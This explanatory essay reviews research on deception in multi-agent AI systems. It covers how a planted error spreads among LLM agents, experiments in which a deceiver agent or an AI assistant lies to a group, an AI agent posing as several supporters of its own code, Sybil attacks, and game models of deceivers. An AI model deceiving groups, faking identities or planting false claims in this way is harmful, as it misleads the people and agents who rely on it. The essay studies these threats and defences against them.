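When the members of a group act on one another's outputs, a false message can influence people and agents who never saw it. Suppose an AI agent reads a forged letter and records that a supplier has a new bank account. A second agent uses that record to update the payment schedule, and a manager approves the schedule. The manager hasn't read the letter, and nothing in the schedule looks suspicious.

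*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how errors spread among connected agents. Agents build on what others tell them, and they store unchecked claims and reuse them. Repetition also makes a claim seem well supported.

### How one false message spreads

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked how single errors spread through six widely used frameworks for coordinating language-model agents. They gave the first agent in each group an outdated notice about a change of data source, and counted other agents as having adopted the error if they repeated or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the error, even in some groups where an agent had the job of reviewing the others' work. The notice was part of the first agent's own instructions, so the experiment doesn't test how hard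 it is to make that agent believe an error.

Their model of the process gives each member *i* a probability *s*ᵢ of having adopted the error, which changes from one round of messages to the next:

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) · *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) · [1 − Π(1 − *β* · *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

Here *β* is the chance that a message from a member who has adopted the error convinces a reader, and *δ* is the chance that a convinced member drops the error in a given round. The product Π covers every member *j* whose messages *i* reads. In groups where everyone read everyone's messages, the best-fitting *β* was 0.37, so a member who reads the error in messages from three convinced members has a 75% chance of adopting it in that round (1 − 0.63³).

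Early on, the error spreads if *β* · *ρ* is greater than *δ*, where *ρ* measures how densely the members are connected (the spectral radius of the network). In a group of five who all read one another's messages, *ρ* is 4, so *β* · *ρ* is about 1.5. Since *δ* is a probability and can't exceed 1, no amount of self-correction would stop the error from spreading at first. The fitted values of *δ* were between 0 and 0.025, so convinced agents hardly ever changed their minds.

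Correcting an error also gets harder with time, because later work depends on it. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step of a project, the group had produced an average of one round of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds when they intervened at the sixth step.

A deceiver can do even more damage if the others need its evidence. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested groups of five agents that each saw part of a story in which characters moved an object around. Together, the agents had enough information to work out where it ended up. They shared what they had seen, held three rounds of discussion and voted. The researchers ran 120 stories with each of three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5), once with only honest agents and once with a deceiver replacing an agent that had seen the final move.

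A majority of the other four agents chose the right place in 72.5% of runs without a deceiver, but in only 14.2% of runs with one. About half the failures ended in a majority for the deceiver's false answer, and the rest ended without agreement. Grok-4.5 did best when everyone was honest and worst when one agent lied, so a group's performance without a deceiver is a poor guide to how it copes with deception. Some of the drop may have come from losing a truthful witness, since the deceiver had replaced one. But agents also adopted the false testimony more readily than the true testimony it replaced, and honest agents kept repeating it after the deceiver had left.

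Adding observers with no evidence of their own made false agreement less common but did not help the group find the truth. Some of the training programmes for people had a similar effect, increasing doubt without improving discernment.

### How the structure of a group changes the damage

The best-known early comparison of group structures is now mainly of historical interest, because it used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into six systems and tested them on programming, mathematics, translation and judging text. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes work to the next, by 10.5% in flat groups, where agents talk to one another as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchies, where one agent oversees others. (The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for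 hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2%, but the ranking was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors.)

This result makes hierarchies look safer than they are, because the faulty agent was a subordinate and the agent at the top was honest. In two of the other systems, corrupting an agent that gave the others their tasks did more damage than corrupting the agent that carried them out. Xie and colleagues found a much larger difference in groups built around a central agent, where an error that started at the centre reached every agent, while one that started with an outer agent reached only 10% to 16% of them.

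*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared structures more carefully by giving five identical agents the same task in each. In one task, the agents predicted whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. The researchers replaced some of the agents' answers with prejudiced ones, yes for every man and no for every woman, and counted how many later decisions changed. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, the model that followed the prejudice most.

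| Where the prejudiced answers entered | Later decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| First agent in a chain | 25% of the second agent's |
| Second agent in a chain | 32% of the third agent's |
| Centre of a star | 27% of the outer agents' |
| One to three outer agents of a star | almost none of the centre's |
| All four outer agents of a star | 13.5% of the centre's |
| Four of five agents who all talk to one another | 12% on average |

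Groups arranged in chains did badly here too, while groups in which everyone talked to everyone did well. Majority voting helped the densely connected groups. In one case, 10% of individual decisions changed, but only 5% of the group's decisions did.

However, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports that false claims spread least in rings, more in fully connected groups, and most in networks where a few hubs have many connections. The two results may be compatible. In the experiment by Chataigner and colleagues, every agent had all the facts about the case, and in the densely connected groups each agent decided before hearing from the others. More connections there meant hearing from more honest colleagues who had also judged the case for themselves. If members rely on one another for facts, more connections mostly give a falsehood more ways to spread. The model by Xie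 and colleagues assumes this pessimistic case, since hearing the truth from an honest colleague does not protect a member from the error.

An organisation choosing a structure should therefore ask first which members can check a claim themselves. If several can, they should record their judgements before discussing them, and then a densely connected group that votes is a good choice. If only one can, adding connections won't help much. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) treats this as a design problem: a network must be accurate in normal use and keep errors from spreading, and there may be no arrangement that does both.

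A falsehood can also be harder to recognise after an intermediary has passed it on. One of the structures was a ring, in which the first agent revised its answer after hearing from the fifth. It changed 14% of its decisions when the prejudiced answer came from the fifth agent, but 28% when it came from the fourth and the fifth passed it on. The researchers suggest that paraphrasing hid the prejudice. Some agents rejected reasoning based on gender but still reversed their decisions, dismissing evidence about women that they had previously found sufficient.

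Telling members to challenge one another can help a group withstand a faulty member. In a chain of programming agents that Huang and colleagues tested, the share of problems solved fell from 76.2% to 43.3% when one agent was faulty. It rose to 70.7% when the researchers told every agent to question what it received, to 74.4% when they added an inspector that corrected messages, and to 75.0% with both. But agents in all six systems the researchers tested could accept faulty code because it included a comment that the bug had already been fixed, and an inspector that believed such comments would offer little protection.

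### A guarantee for up to a third of the members

Computer scientists have studied a stricter version of this problem since around 1980, when Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport asked how computers could agree if some of them behaved arbitrarily, including by sending conflicting messages to different computers. They proved that if members cannot sign messages, a group with *f* faulty members can reach agreement only if it has at least 3*f* + 1 members in total. A group of ten can tolerate three faulty members, but a group of nine can tolerate only two. The problem became known as the Byzantine generals problem, after a story in their 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

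A group of three cannot reliably coordinate if even one member lies. Suppose a manager tells two clerks whether to pay an invoice, and the clerks must both do the same thing. The manager tells clerk A "pay", but clerk B tells her that the manager told him "hold". Clerk A can't tell whether the manager gave conflicting instructions or clerk B is lying, because she would hear the same words either way.

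Adding a third clerk solves the problem. Each clerk tells the other two what the manager said, and then follows the majority of the three versions she has heard. If the manager is honest and one clerk lies, each honest clerk has heard two true versions and one false one. If the manager is the liar, all three clerks are honest and compare the same three versions, so they reach the same decision. Larger groups with more liars need more rounds of exchanges.

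The guarantee holds whatever the faulty members do, as long as there are no more than *f* of them. With even one more, it no longer applies. It also ensures only that the honest members agree, not that what they agree on is true. If a forged invoice has fooled an honest manager, the procedure ensures that every honest clerk pays it.

Deceivers can easily exceed the limit if they can persuade others. When a group is trying to reach a correct answer, an honest member who believes a lie counts as faulty, because she passes it on as a liar would. A group of 100 can tolerate 33 faulty members. If it starts with 10 deceivers, they need to persuade only 24 of the 90 honest members to exceed that limit. AI agents built on the same model might all believe the same lie, which could push the number of faulty members past the limit all at once.

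Deceivers can also add fake members to a group. In the same group of 100, the 10 deceivers would need 35 fake accounts, so that 45 of the 135 members would be faulty, one more than the group can tolerate. In a group of ten that already has three deceivers, one fake account is enough. John Douceur named this the "Sybil attack" in 2002 and argued that, without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, it is always possible under realistic conditions. AI agents make the attack easier because each fake member can hold its own conversations.

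### Systems that recover from any state

Self-stabilising systems, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described in 1974, offer a different guarantee. They return to correct behaviour from any state, provided the faults then stop.

One of his examples is a ring of machines that must take turns. Each machine holds a number and can read the number of the machine before it. The first machine may act if its number equals the last machine's, and it then adds one to its own, going back to zero after the highest number allowed. Any other machine may act if its number differs from that of the machine before it, and it then copies that number. Suppose a fault leaves three machines holding 2, 0 and 1. The second and third may both act, which is an error. If the second goes first, it copies the 2, and the machines hold 2, 2 and 1. Now only the third may act, and from then on exactly one machine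 has a turn at a time, without any machine having to detect the error.

The Byzantine guarantee protects a group while a limited number of its members are deceiving it. Self-stabilisation gives no protection during a disruption, but the group recovers afterwards however many machines were affected, provided the machines still follow their rules. A machine that has stopped copying its neighbour's number won't recover by itself, and a deceiver who rewrites an agent's instructions does this kind of damage.

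The agents that Yan and colleagues tested were not self-stabilising, since they kept repeating the false claim in their discussions after the deceiver had left. Dijkstra's ring recovers because its normal operation overwrites wrong numbers. A group could recover in a similar way by regularly discarding its working summary and rebuilding it from the original records. This would take time and would work only if the deceiver had not altered the records.

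### Experiments with people in the group

Very few experiments have put several people in a group with a deceptive AI agent, and most of the recent work uses only AI agents or existing data. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had copies of one language model play a game of deception, and left groups that include both people and AI agents to future research. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) used an existing dataset.

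The most relevant experiment is *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), in which 75 students answered 25 trivia questions in teams of three with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted, and the team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. For the first ten questions, the assistant gave correct answers 75% of the time. After that, without the students' knowledge, it chose when to lie so as to reduce the team's score.

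The researchers tested two versions of the deceptive assistant. Scores fell with both, but the fall was statistically significant with only one. The students gave the assistant's answers fewer points as they saw more of its mistakes, but not quickly enough to keep scores from falling. They also learned the correct answer after every question, which a team outside the laboratory seldom does. However, the experiment compared early rounds with later ones, so tiredness or harder questions could explain part of the fall.

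Agents can change a group considerably without deceiving anyone. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents repeatedly describe an abstract shape to randomly chosen partners for 40 rounds, and measured how similar their descriptions became. Compared with all-human groups, the final descriptions were 8% more similar when one member in eight was an AI agent, 23% less similar when a third were, and 15% less similar when half were. When three-quarters were agents, agreement was strong again, but mostly on the agents' way of describing the shape. People in mostly human groups said it looked like a sitting rabbit, while groups dominated by agents listed triangles and squares.

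The agents made up a third of the members but contributed 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary, partly because they started out with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. If deceptive agents had the same advantages, their share of the group would understate their influence. Strong agreement would not show that a group had avoided manipulation either, since groups agreed about equally well whether people or agents led.

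Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to get ethically. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses messages from a field experiment in which AI agents with invented identities joined an online discussion and tried to persuade people who had not consented to take part. Moderators and users learned of the experiment only after it had finished, and they objected. The messages show which tactics the agents used, but not how a group would have organised itself if it had known it might contain deceivers.

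### Keeping a shared resource alive

Two other studies tested whether groups could keep cooperating under pressure. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a game where players collected apples from an orchard. Apples grew back more slowly when fewer were left, and a tree died if someone took its last apple. A program that harvested greedily played alongside each group, and apples vanished at random one to three times per game.

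The researchers scored resilience by comparing four measures with an undisturbed baseline: the number of apples left, the number of trees left, how equally players shared the apples, and how regularly they ate. They combined the four with a harmonic mean, so one poor result lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. For example, scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57.

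Human groups scored consistently higher than the AI groups and stayed resilient as the shocks grew worse. Communication helped the human groups only slightly. The AI groups deteriorated sharply without communication and did better with it, but still collapsed under the worst shocks. In a longer game with slower regrowth, which only people played, about 60% of the trees survived. People apparently left the last apples alone, while the agents tended to take them.

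This comparison is better evidence about GPT-4 than about current models. The agents also had to work from written descriptions of a game that people could see. The greedy program did not hide what it was doing, so players could respond to its behaviour without first working out whom to believe, which is often the hardest part of dealing with a deceiver.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had groups of five AI agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needed seven fish per round to survive. In some groups, agents could change the rules by proposing laws, written as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority approved them. When fish were plentiful, all agents survived all 12 rounds in 75% of runs with lawmaking and 52.5% of runs without it. The difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting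 for the number of comparisons, so it is only suggestive.

When the lake could sustain a catch of only 28 fish per round, enough for four of the five agents, making laws hardly helped, and only 2.5% of groups avoided starvation. The agents often proposed expelling a member and then voted the proposal down. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start raised the share that avoided starvation to 27.5%, and nearly all of these groups kept all five members. A reserve could similarly help a group survive deception by giving it time to find a solution other than expelling the first suspect.

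The voting had a weakness that a deceiver could use. Before each vote, agents saw a preview of what the law would do. When the preview showed a named member being expelled immediately, 8% of votes were in favour. When the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis, so that the preview showed nobody leaving, 55% were. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, although most of them described the expulsion correctly. Some of the difference may be reasonable, since the crisis might never come. But the result suggests that an agent could get a harmful rule approved without making a false statement, by choosing when the rule's effects appear. Groups that let agents write rules should therefore have someone other than the proposer test each rule under bad conditions as well as current ones.

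### Knowing who said what

Many of these problems are easier to manage if members know who is speaking and where a claim came from. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose shared systems for this, somewhat like those that let a browser check that a website is genuine. One would give each agent an identifier linked to information such as its developer, certifications and past incidents. Another would tie an agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. They also propose systems for reporting incidents and undoing agents' actions.

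Checking who owns each account makes it harder for an attacker to exceed the limit on faulty members. If every account needed a £200 deposit from an identifiable owner, the 35 fake accounts in the earlier example would need £7,000 in deposits, and a shared owner could expose them. In the attack on an open-source project that AISI reported, one agent posed as several people who supported its code. The maintainer could have discounted this support if he had known that it all came from one source.

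Signatures help even more. In the example of the manager and two clerks, if the manager signed every instruction, clerk B could not invent an instruction to "hold", and the clerks could tell if the manager had signed two conflicting instructions. The 1982 paper showed that if nobody can forge signatures and messages arrive on time, honest members can agree no matter how many others are faulty. They can still agree on something false, and a signature proves little if a deceiver has taken control of the agent that signs.

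Reputation gives agents, or their owners, a reason to stay honest, but a large enough gain from fraud can outweigh it. An owner who expects to earn £5,000 from an agent's good name has little reason to risk it for a £2,000 fraud, but much more reason if the fraud would bring in £20,000. Reputation also fails if a disgraced agent can return under a new name. In 2001, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that when people can change names freely, groups have to distrust all newcomers, including honest ones.

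Tracing claims is a separate task from identifying speakers. Xie and colleagues built a layer that splits each message into claims and records each claim's source. It passes on claims that agree with confirmed ones, blocks claims that contradict them, and marks the rest as uncertain or checks them against outside evidence. In their tests, this kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. A group with such a record could also see that five members repeating a claim all got it from the same letter, and count them as one source.

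The layer's weak point is its list of confirmed claims. If a false claim gets onto the list, the layer will block true claims that contradict it. A group therefore needs a way to reopen confirmed claims, but a deceiver will try to exploit that too.

Records of who told whom what are also a privacy risk. A manager could use them to find out which employee reported a problem to the press, and a government could use them to find its critics. In 2024, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer would give each person only one, which would limit fake accounts. But people could still lend or sell their credentials to an AI agent, and anonymity would make it harder to hold them responsible.

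Any such requirement also excludes some people. The World Bank estimates that around 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and a £200 deposit that a criminal group can easily afford may be too much for a student. The student who exposed the malicious code was a stranger to the project, so a rule that only established members could comment would have blocked him. A project could exclude fewer people by requiring identification only for actions such as approving code, voting or moving money, and letting anyone report a problem.

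## What population models say about living with deceivers

In most group experiments, the researchers decided how many members would deceive. In a society that number can change, because people notice who does well. If sellers with fake reviews earn more than honest ones, some honest sellers will start faking reviews too. If customers then begin checking reviews, some sellers will stop faking them.

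Evolutionary game models simulate this process. Each member of a population has a strategy, such as telling the truth or deceiving, and earns a payoff from dealing with the others. From time to time a member compares its payoff with someone else's and may copy that member's strategy. The usual rule gives the probability of copying as

1 / (1 + e^(−*s* · *d*))

Here *d* is how much more the other member earns, and *s* is the strength of imitation. If *s* is zero, members copy with probability one half, whatever the difference in earnings. If *s* is very large, members switch to any strategy that earns even slightly more. Members also switch at random now and then, so a strategy that has died out can return.

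### Free-riding in disguise

*The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) treats shared knowledge as a public good, which everyone can use whether or not they add to it. Its simulated society has 100 agents. In each game, five agents can each put one unit into a common pot, which is then tripled and split equally among all five.

If everyone contributes, each agent gets back three units, a gain of two. If one agent holds back, everyone receives 2.4 units, so that agent gains 2.4 and the others gain 1.4. Each contributed unit returns 0.6 to its contributor, so an agent always gains more by holding back unless somebody punishes it. Agents can also stay out of the game and take a guaranteed 0.3.

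Some agents are punishers, who contribute and also pay to fine open free-riders. Deceivers also contribute nothing, but punishers leave them alone because they look like contributors. Only investigators can catch deceivers, and investigators have to pay for every agent they question, honest or not. Ordinary cooperators pay a small tax that rewards punishers and investigators.

Deceiving has a cost too:

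cost = *A* · (1 − *t*) · (1 − *q*) + 0.8 · *n* · (1 − *q*)

The first term is the mental effort of keeping up the pretence. *A* is the number of agents who appear to cooperate, all of whom the deceiver has to convince. *t* is trust, the share of the population that isn't openly free-riding, and *q* is the deceiver's skill, from 0 to 1. The second term is the risk of exposure, which grows with the number of investigators, *n*. The model multiplies the total by 4/99, the chance that a given other agent is in the same five-player game.

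Suppose the society has 20 open free-riders and 80 apparent cooperators, 10 of whom are investigators. A deceiver with a skill of 0.5 then loses (80 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 10 × 0.5) × 4/99, or about 0.48 units, and saves the one unit it would have contributed. If all 20 open free-riders reformed, trust would be complete and the loss would fall by two-thirds, to 0.16 units, making deception more rewarding. The formula draws on truth-default theory, since deceivers do best where nobody has reason to be suspicious.

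Sarkadi and colleagues simulated six versions of the society, which differed in who was present and who did the policing. They ran each version 1,000 times for 100,000 rounds, starting with only open free-riders. The table shows the average share of agents who ended up contributing, including punishers and investigators.

| Version of the society | Very strong imitation | Weaker imitation |
|---|---|---|
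| Punishers, no deceivers | 99% | 99% |
| Punishers and deceivers, no investigators | 19.5% | 19.3% |
| Investigators, plus punishers who pay a fixed fee in advance | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| Investigators, plus punishers who pay for each free-rider they fine | 20.3% | 20.2% |
| Investigators who also punish free-riders, with a fixed fee in advance | 13.4% | 13.9% |
| Investigators who also punish free-riders, case by case | 77.0% | 27.8% |

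Without deceivers, nearly every agent became a punisher. Once deception was possible, deceivers rose to 29% of the population and open free-riders to 32%. Agents probably switched from punishing to deceiving because punishers still had to contribute, while deceivers avoided both the contribution and the fines. With fewer punishers, open free-riding became safe again.

Adding investigators who dealt only with deceivers hardly helped, because open free-riders then did well. Having the same agent deal with both deceivers and open free-riders restored cooperation, but only when that agent acted case by case and imitation was very strong. Even then, results varied a lot between runs, with these investigators making up 74% of the population on average and a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

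### Why the successful scheme is fragile

Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that societies need to learn quickly how to identify and punish deceivers. But even the "weaker" imitation in their simulations is strong. When *s*, the strength of imitation, is 1,000, an agent that compares itself with another earning 0.01 units more has a 99.995% chance of copying it. The successful scheme requires agents to respond to much smaller differences.

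The published payoffs suggest why. In a society of 99 investigators and one ordinary cooperator, an investigator earns about 0.0002 units more than the cooperator. If imitation is perfect, no investigator ever copies the cooperator. If *s* is 1,000, imitation is imperfect, and an investigator who compares itself with the cooperator copies it about 45% of the time. When there are two cooperators, they earn about 0.02 units more than the investigators, whose payoffs are reduced by questioning them both. Cooperators then multiply until few investigators are left, and deceivers can return.

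Honest members of this society free-ride on the investigators, since they are protected without doing any checking. Paying investigators better would be a more practical remedy than faster imitation, and Sarkadi and colleagues found that a higher tax increased the number of investigators in the successful scheme. In the society without investigators, however, a higher tax led to more deception because it burdened honest members and did nothing to stop deceivers.

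Sarkadi and colleagues also take the results as evidence for decentralised policing, because they see the fixed fee as representing a central institution. But the payoffs suggest a narrower explanation. An investigator in the centralised scheme loses 0.7 units to this fee in every game, even when there is nobody left to catch, so it would do better as an ordinary cooperator. Raising the penalty for deception began to help only at about a thousand times its normal size. A real agency with salaried staff doesn't charge its inspectors when they have no cases, so the result is weak evidence against regulators or professional fact-checkers.

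Some real systems resemble the case-by-case scheme. Sarkadi and colleagues cite Silk Road, an illegal online market where buyers could look up a seller's record in public forums and members received rewards for exposing dishonest vendors. This system worked well enough to make the site a leading place to buy drugs.

Skilled deceivers defeat even the best of the six schemes. As skill approached its maximum, deception took over whether or not investigators were present. This result is partly built into the formula, which multiplies both of a deceiver's losses by (1 − *q*), so a perfect deceiver loses nothing. A lone deceiver among 99 investigators loses 3.2 × (1 − *q*) units and saves one, so by these payoffs deception becomes profitable at a skill of roughly 0.7. No society in the model can have more investigators than that, so deterring more skilled deceivers would require heavier penalties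 or better methods of investigation.

### A cycle of deceiving, checking and trusting

The public goods model has many parts, which makes it hard to see what drives the results. In 2024, Stefan Sarkadi and Peter Lewis proposed a simpler model, the Deceiver's Game, with only three strategies. Deceivers lead others to false beliefs, truth-tellers are honest and check nothing, and investigators are honest and give up some of their payoff to check what others say. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) uses the game to test what happens when some members of the population are AI agents whose strategy never changes.

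Each entry in this table is the payoff to the member named at the start of the row.

| | Meets a deceiver | Meets a truth-teller | Meets an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | *β* − *θ* | (1 − *ε*)(*γ* − *θ*) |
| Truth-teller | *θ* − *β* | 0 | *γ* |
| Investigator | (1 − *ε*)(*θ* − *γ*) | −*γ* | 0 |

In this model, *β* is the payoff gained by deceiving a truth-teller, *θ* the payoff lost by deceiving, and *γ* the payoff lost by checking. The "exposure" term *ε* is meant to represent a penalty for being caught, and setting it to zero removes that penalty. Whatever one member of a pair gains, the other loses, so the payoffs measure who does better than whom. A society of truth-tellers is no better off in this model than a society of deceivers, so the model can't show how much harm deception does overall.

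Song and colleagues mostly used *β* = 0.5, *γ* = 0.25 and *θ* = 0.4. With these values and no exposure term, deceivers beat truth-tellers by 0.1, investigators beat deceivers by 0.15, and truth-tellers beat investigators by 0.25 because checking lowers investigators' payoffs. The three strategies form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. When most members are truth-tellers, deception spreads. Investigators then benefit from the deceivers and multiply, until deceivers are so rare that checking is not worthwhile. Members stop checking, and deception becomes advantageous again.

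A society at the most honest point of this cycle is about to become vulnerable. An auditor would find a lot of checking and very little deception, and might recommend less checking.

The matrix implies a balance point at which all three strategies earn the same. Song and colleagues studied the game by simulation, but a short calculation gives the point for a population in which everyone meets everyone. Let *D*, *T* and *I* be the shares of deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators. Gains and losses cancel out across the population, so if all three strategies earn the same, they must all earn zero:

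- Deceivers: (*β* − *θ*)*T* − (*θ* − *γ*)*I* = 0
- Truth-tellers: −(*β* − *θ*)*D* + *γI* = 0
- Investigators: (*θ* − *γ*)*D* − *γT* = 0

The last two equations give *I* = *D*(*β* − *θ*)/*γ* and *T* = *D*(*θ* − *γ*)/*γ*. Since the three shares add up to 1, *D* · *β*/*γ* = 1, and therefore:

*D* = *γ*/*β*, *T* = (*θ* − *γ*)/*β*, *I* = (*β* − *θ*)/*β*

This holds only if *γ* < *θ* < *β*. The population circles this point without settling at it. Under the simplest imitation rule, the average over a full cycle equals the balance point, but steeper imitation or a network of limited contacts can change the average.

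| | Deceivers | Truth-tellers | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard values | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Checking costs half as much (*γ* = 0.125) | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| Deceiving costs more (*θ* = 0.45) | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Deceiving gains less (*β* = 0.45) | 56% | 33% | 11% |

Halving the cost of checking halves the number of deceivers but doesn't change the number of investigators. Raising the cost of deception doesn't reduce the number of deceivers, and lowering its reward slightly increases their number. Each strategy's share depends on what keeps the other two in balance, so if deception becomes less worthwhile, society needs fewer investigators to hold it in check, and enough members stop checking to make deception as worthwhile as before.

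*Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) reported similarly surprising results from an earlier model. Its population mixed members who cooperate only with other cooperators, open defectors, and defectors who give up some of their payoff to look cooperative. Deceivers could do better when hiding reduced their payoff more, and a higher chance of identifying defectors didn't necessarily favour cooperation. Again, the reason was that each strategy could beat one of the others and lose to another.

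Penalties can still matter, because a large enough change in them ends the cycle. If the loss from deceiving exceeds the gain (*θ* above *β*), truth-tellers beat both other strategies and deception dies out. If the loss from deceiving is smaller than the loss from checking (*θ* below *γ*), deceivers beat both other strategies.

Song and colleagues report that increasing the exposure term, *ε*, did not end the cycle and moved the population away from truth-tellers and towards deceivers and investigators. A deceiver who meets an investigator earns (1 − *ε*)(*γ* − *θ*). When *γ* is below *θ*, this is a loss, and a larger *ε* makes it smaller. With the standard values, the deceiver loses 0.15 if *ε* is zero but only 0.03 if *ε* is 0.8. The balance point moves as one would expect, to 66% deceivers, 8% truth-tellers and 26% investigators. Because the supposed penalty reduces the deceiver's loss,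 this result does not show that punishing exposed deceivers fails.

If investigators also took a real penalty of 0.15 units from each deceiver they met, like a bounty, the deceiver's loss would rise to 0.30 units. At the balance point, the share of deceivers would then fall from 50% to 38%, truth-tellers would rise to 46%, and investigators would fall to 15%.

### Adding agents that never change

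Song and colleagues tested whether adding AI agents that always tell the truth could make a society more honest. They fixed the strategies of some of their 900 agents, and called these agents "zealots". The other agents could meet and copy the zealots but not change them. Fixed truth-tellers represent AI systems that give accurate information but never challenge anyone, and fixed investigators represent systems that audit or check facts.

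The researchers used three networks. In the square grid, each agent had four neighbours. In the "scale-free" network, most agents had few connections and a few hubs had many, as on social media. In the fully connected network, every agent dealt with every other agent. The table shows which number of fixed agents had the strongest effect.

| Network | Fixed truth-tellers: density and resulting deceivers | Fixed investigators: density and resulting truth-tellers |
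|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 13%, giving 85.1% | 29%, giving 66.0% |
| Scale-free | 2%, giving 88.8% | 1%, giving 74.1% |
| Fully connected | 30%, giving 70.0% | 20%, giving 80.0% |

Agents fixed as truth-tellers led the other agents to deceive more, because the truth-tellers were easy victims who never learned. Agents fixed as investigators led the others to deceive less. Similarly, adding thousands of honest but trusting AI buyers to an online marketplace could make fraud more profitable, even though the average participant would be more honest at first.

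In the scale-free network, 9 investigators among 900 agents were enough to produce the strongest effect. The researchers placed fixed agents at random, so some may have landed on hubs. They also added up an agent's payoffs from all its contacts instead of averaging them, which gives a hub's successes and failures more influence over whom others copy. It would therefore be risky to assume that making 1% of people investigators would transform a real social network.

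The effects did not keep growing as the researchers added more fixed agents. In the scale-free network, the effects peaked, declined and then partly recovered at a density of about 30%. Song and colleagues conclude that organisations should calibrate the number of such agents rather than simply maximise it.

The balance point helps explain the fully connected results. Its shares include fixed agents, so fixed truth-tellers mostly replace agents who would have told the truth anyway, as long as they make up less than 30% of the population. Above 30%, deceivers have so many victims that they always earn more than investigators, and every agent that can change ends up deceiving. The limit for fixed investigators is 20%, above which telling the truth always earns more than deceiving, and deception dies out. The simulated effects peaked at these same densities.

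The decline after the peak may only reflect how the percentages were calculated. Song and colleagues describe them as shares of the agents that can change, but 70% and 80% are also the shares of the whole population that can change when 30% or 20% of agents are fixed. If the percentages actually count everyone, all the changeable agents had already switched at the peak, and the figure fell afterward only because there were fewer of them. Investigators beyond 20% would then waste money without bringing deception back. This doesn't explain the fall and recovery in the scale-free network, so "more is not always better" may still be true there.

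In other models, helping everybody can work better than helping only those who cooperate. Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, simulated people and AI agents who meet once and can help each other at some loss to themselves. "Samaritan" AI agents help everybody, and "discriminatory" ones help only those who cooperate. Samaritans led to more cooperation among people when imitation was weak, while discriminatory agents led to more when imitation was strong.

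The payoffs explain the difference. Let *b* be the benefit of receiving help and *c* the cost of giving it. Someone who meets a Samaritan gets *b* either way and saves *c* by not helping, so each Samaritan gives selfishness an advantage of *c*. Someone who meets a discriminatory agent gets *b* − *c* by helping and nothing otherwise, which favours helping. These payoffs decide the outcome when imitation is strong. When it is weak, people often copy others regardless of payoff, and Samaritans are always there as cooperators to copy. In their main analysis, Booker and colleagues assumed that discriminatory agents always know who intends to cooperate, although deceivers hide their intentions.

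Agents that always tell the truth might therefore do less harm, or even some good, among people who follow common behavior as well as behavior with high payoffs. Song and colleagues used fairly strong imitation throughout. In both models, when members follow payoffs closely, an honest agent that treats liars and truth-tellers alike encourages lying.

### Damage that outlasts the deceivers

The number of deceivers can be a poor measure of the damage they do. Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018), in *Information-theoretic models of deception*, simulated 50 agents who repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate with the other or exploit them. If both cooperated, each got 3 points, and if both exploited, each got 1. If only one cooperated, the exploiter got 5 and the cooperator got nothing. In each generation, two offspring replaced the two agents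 with the lowest scores.

Many of the agents used strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the last opponent's move. They remembered their last three experiences but not who was responsible for them. In one experiment, deceivers could replace these memories with random moves, to imitate propaganda that spreads confusion. In a second experiment, they could replace every memory of exploitation with one of cooperation, to imitate propaganda that spreads a specific falsehood.

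The deceivers spread confusion but remained few. Each deception used up some of their resources, while open exploiters benefited from the confusion without using any of their own and gradually displaced them. But even small, short-lived groups of deceivers drove out many of the cooperative agents, which left exploiters in a strong position. A deception campaign could similarly fail to win anyone over and still make people less willing to cooperate, which would benefit others who had no part in it.

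Deceivers who planted false memories spread and faded in repeated waves. After each wave, exploiters dominated for many generations, so a government would have been wrong to declare the problem over once the deceivers had gone. Cooperators eventually recovered because they did well when they met one another, but then the next wave of deceivers began.

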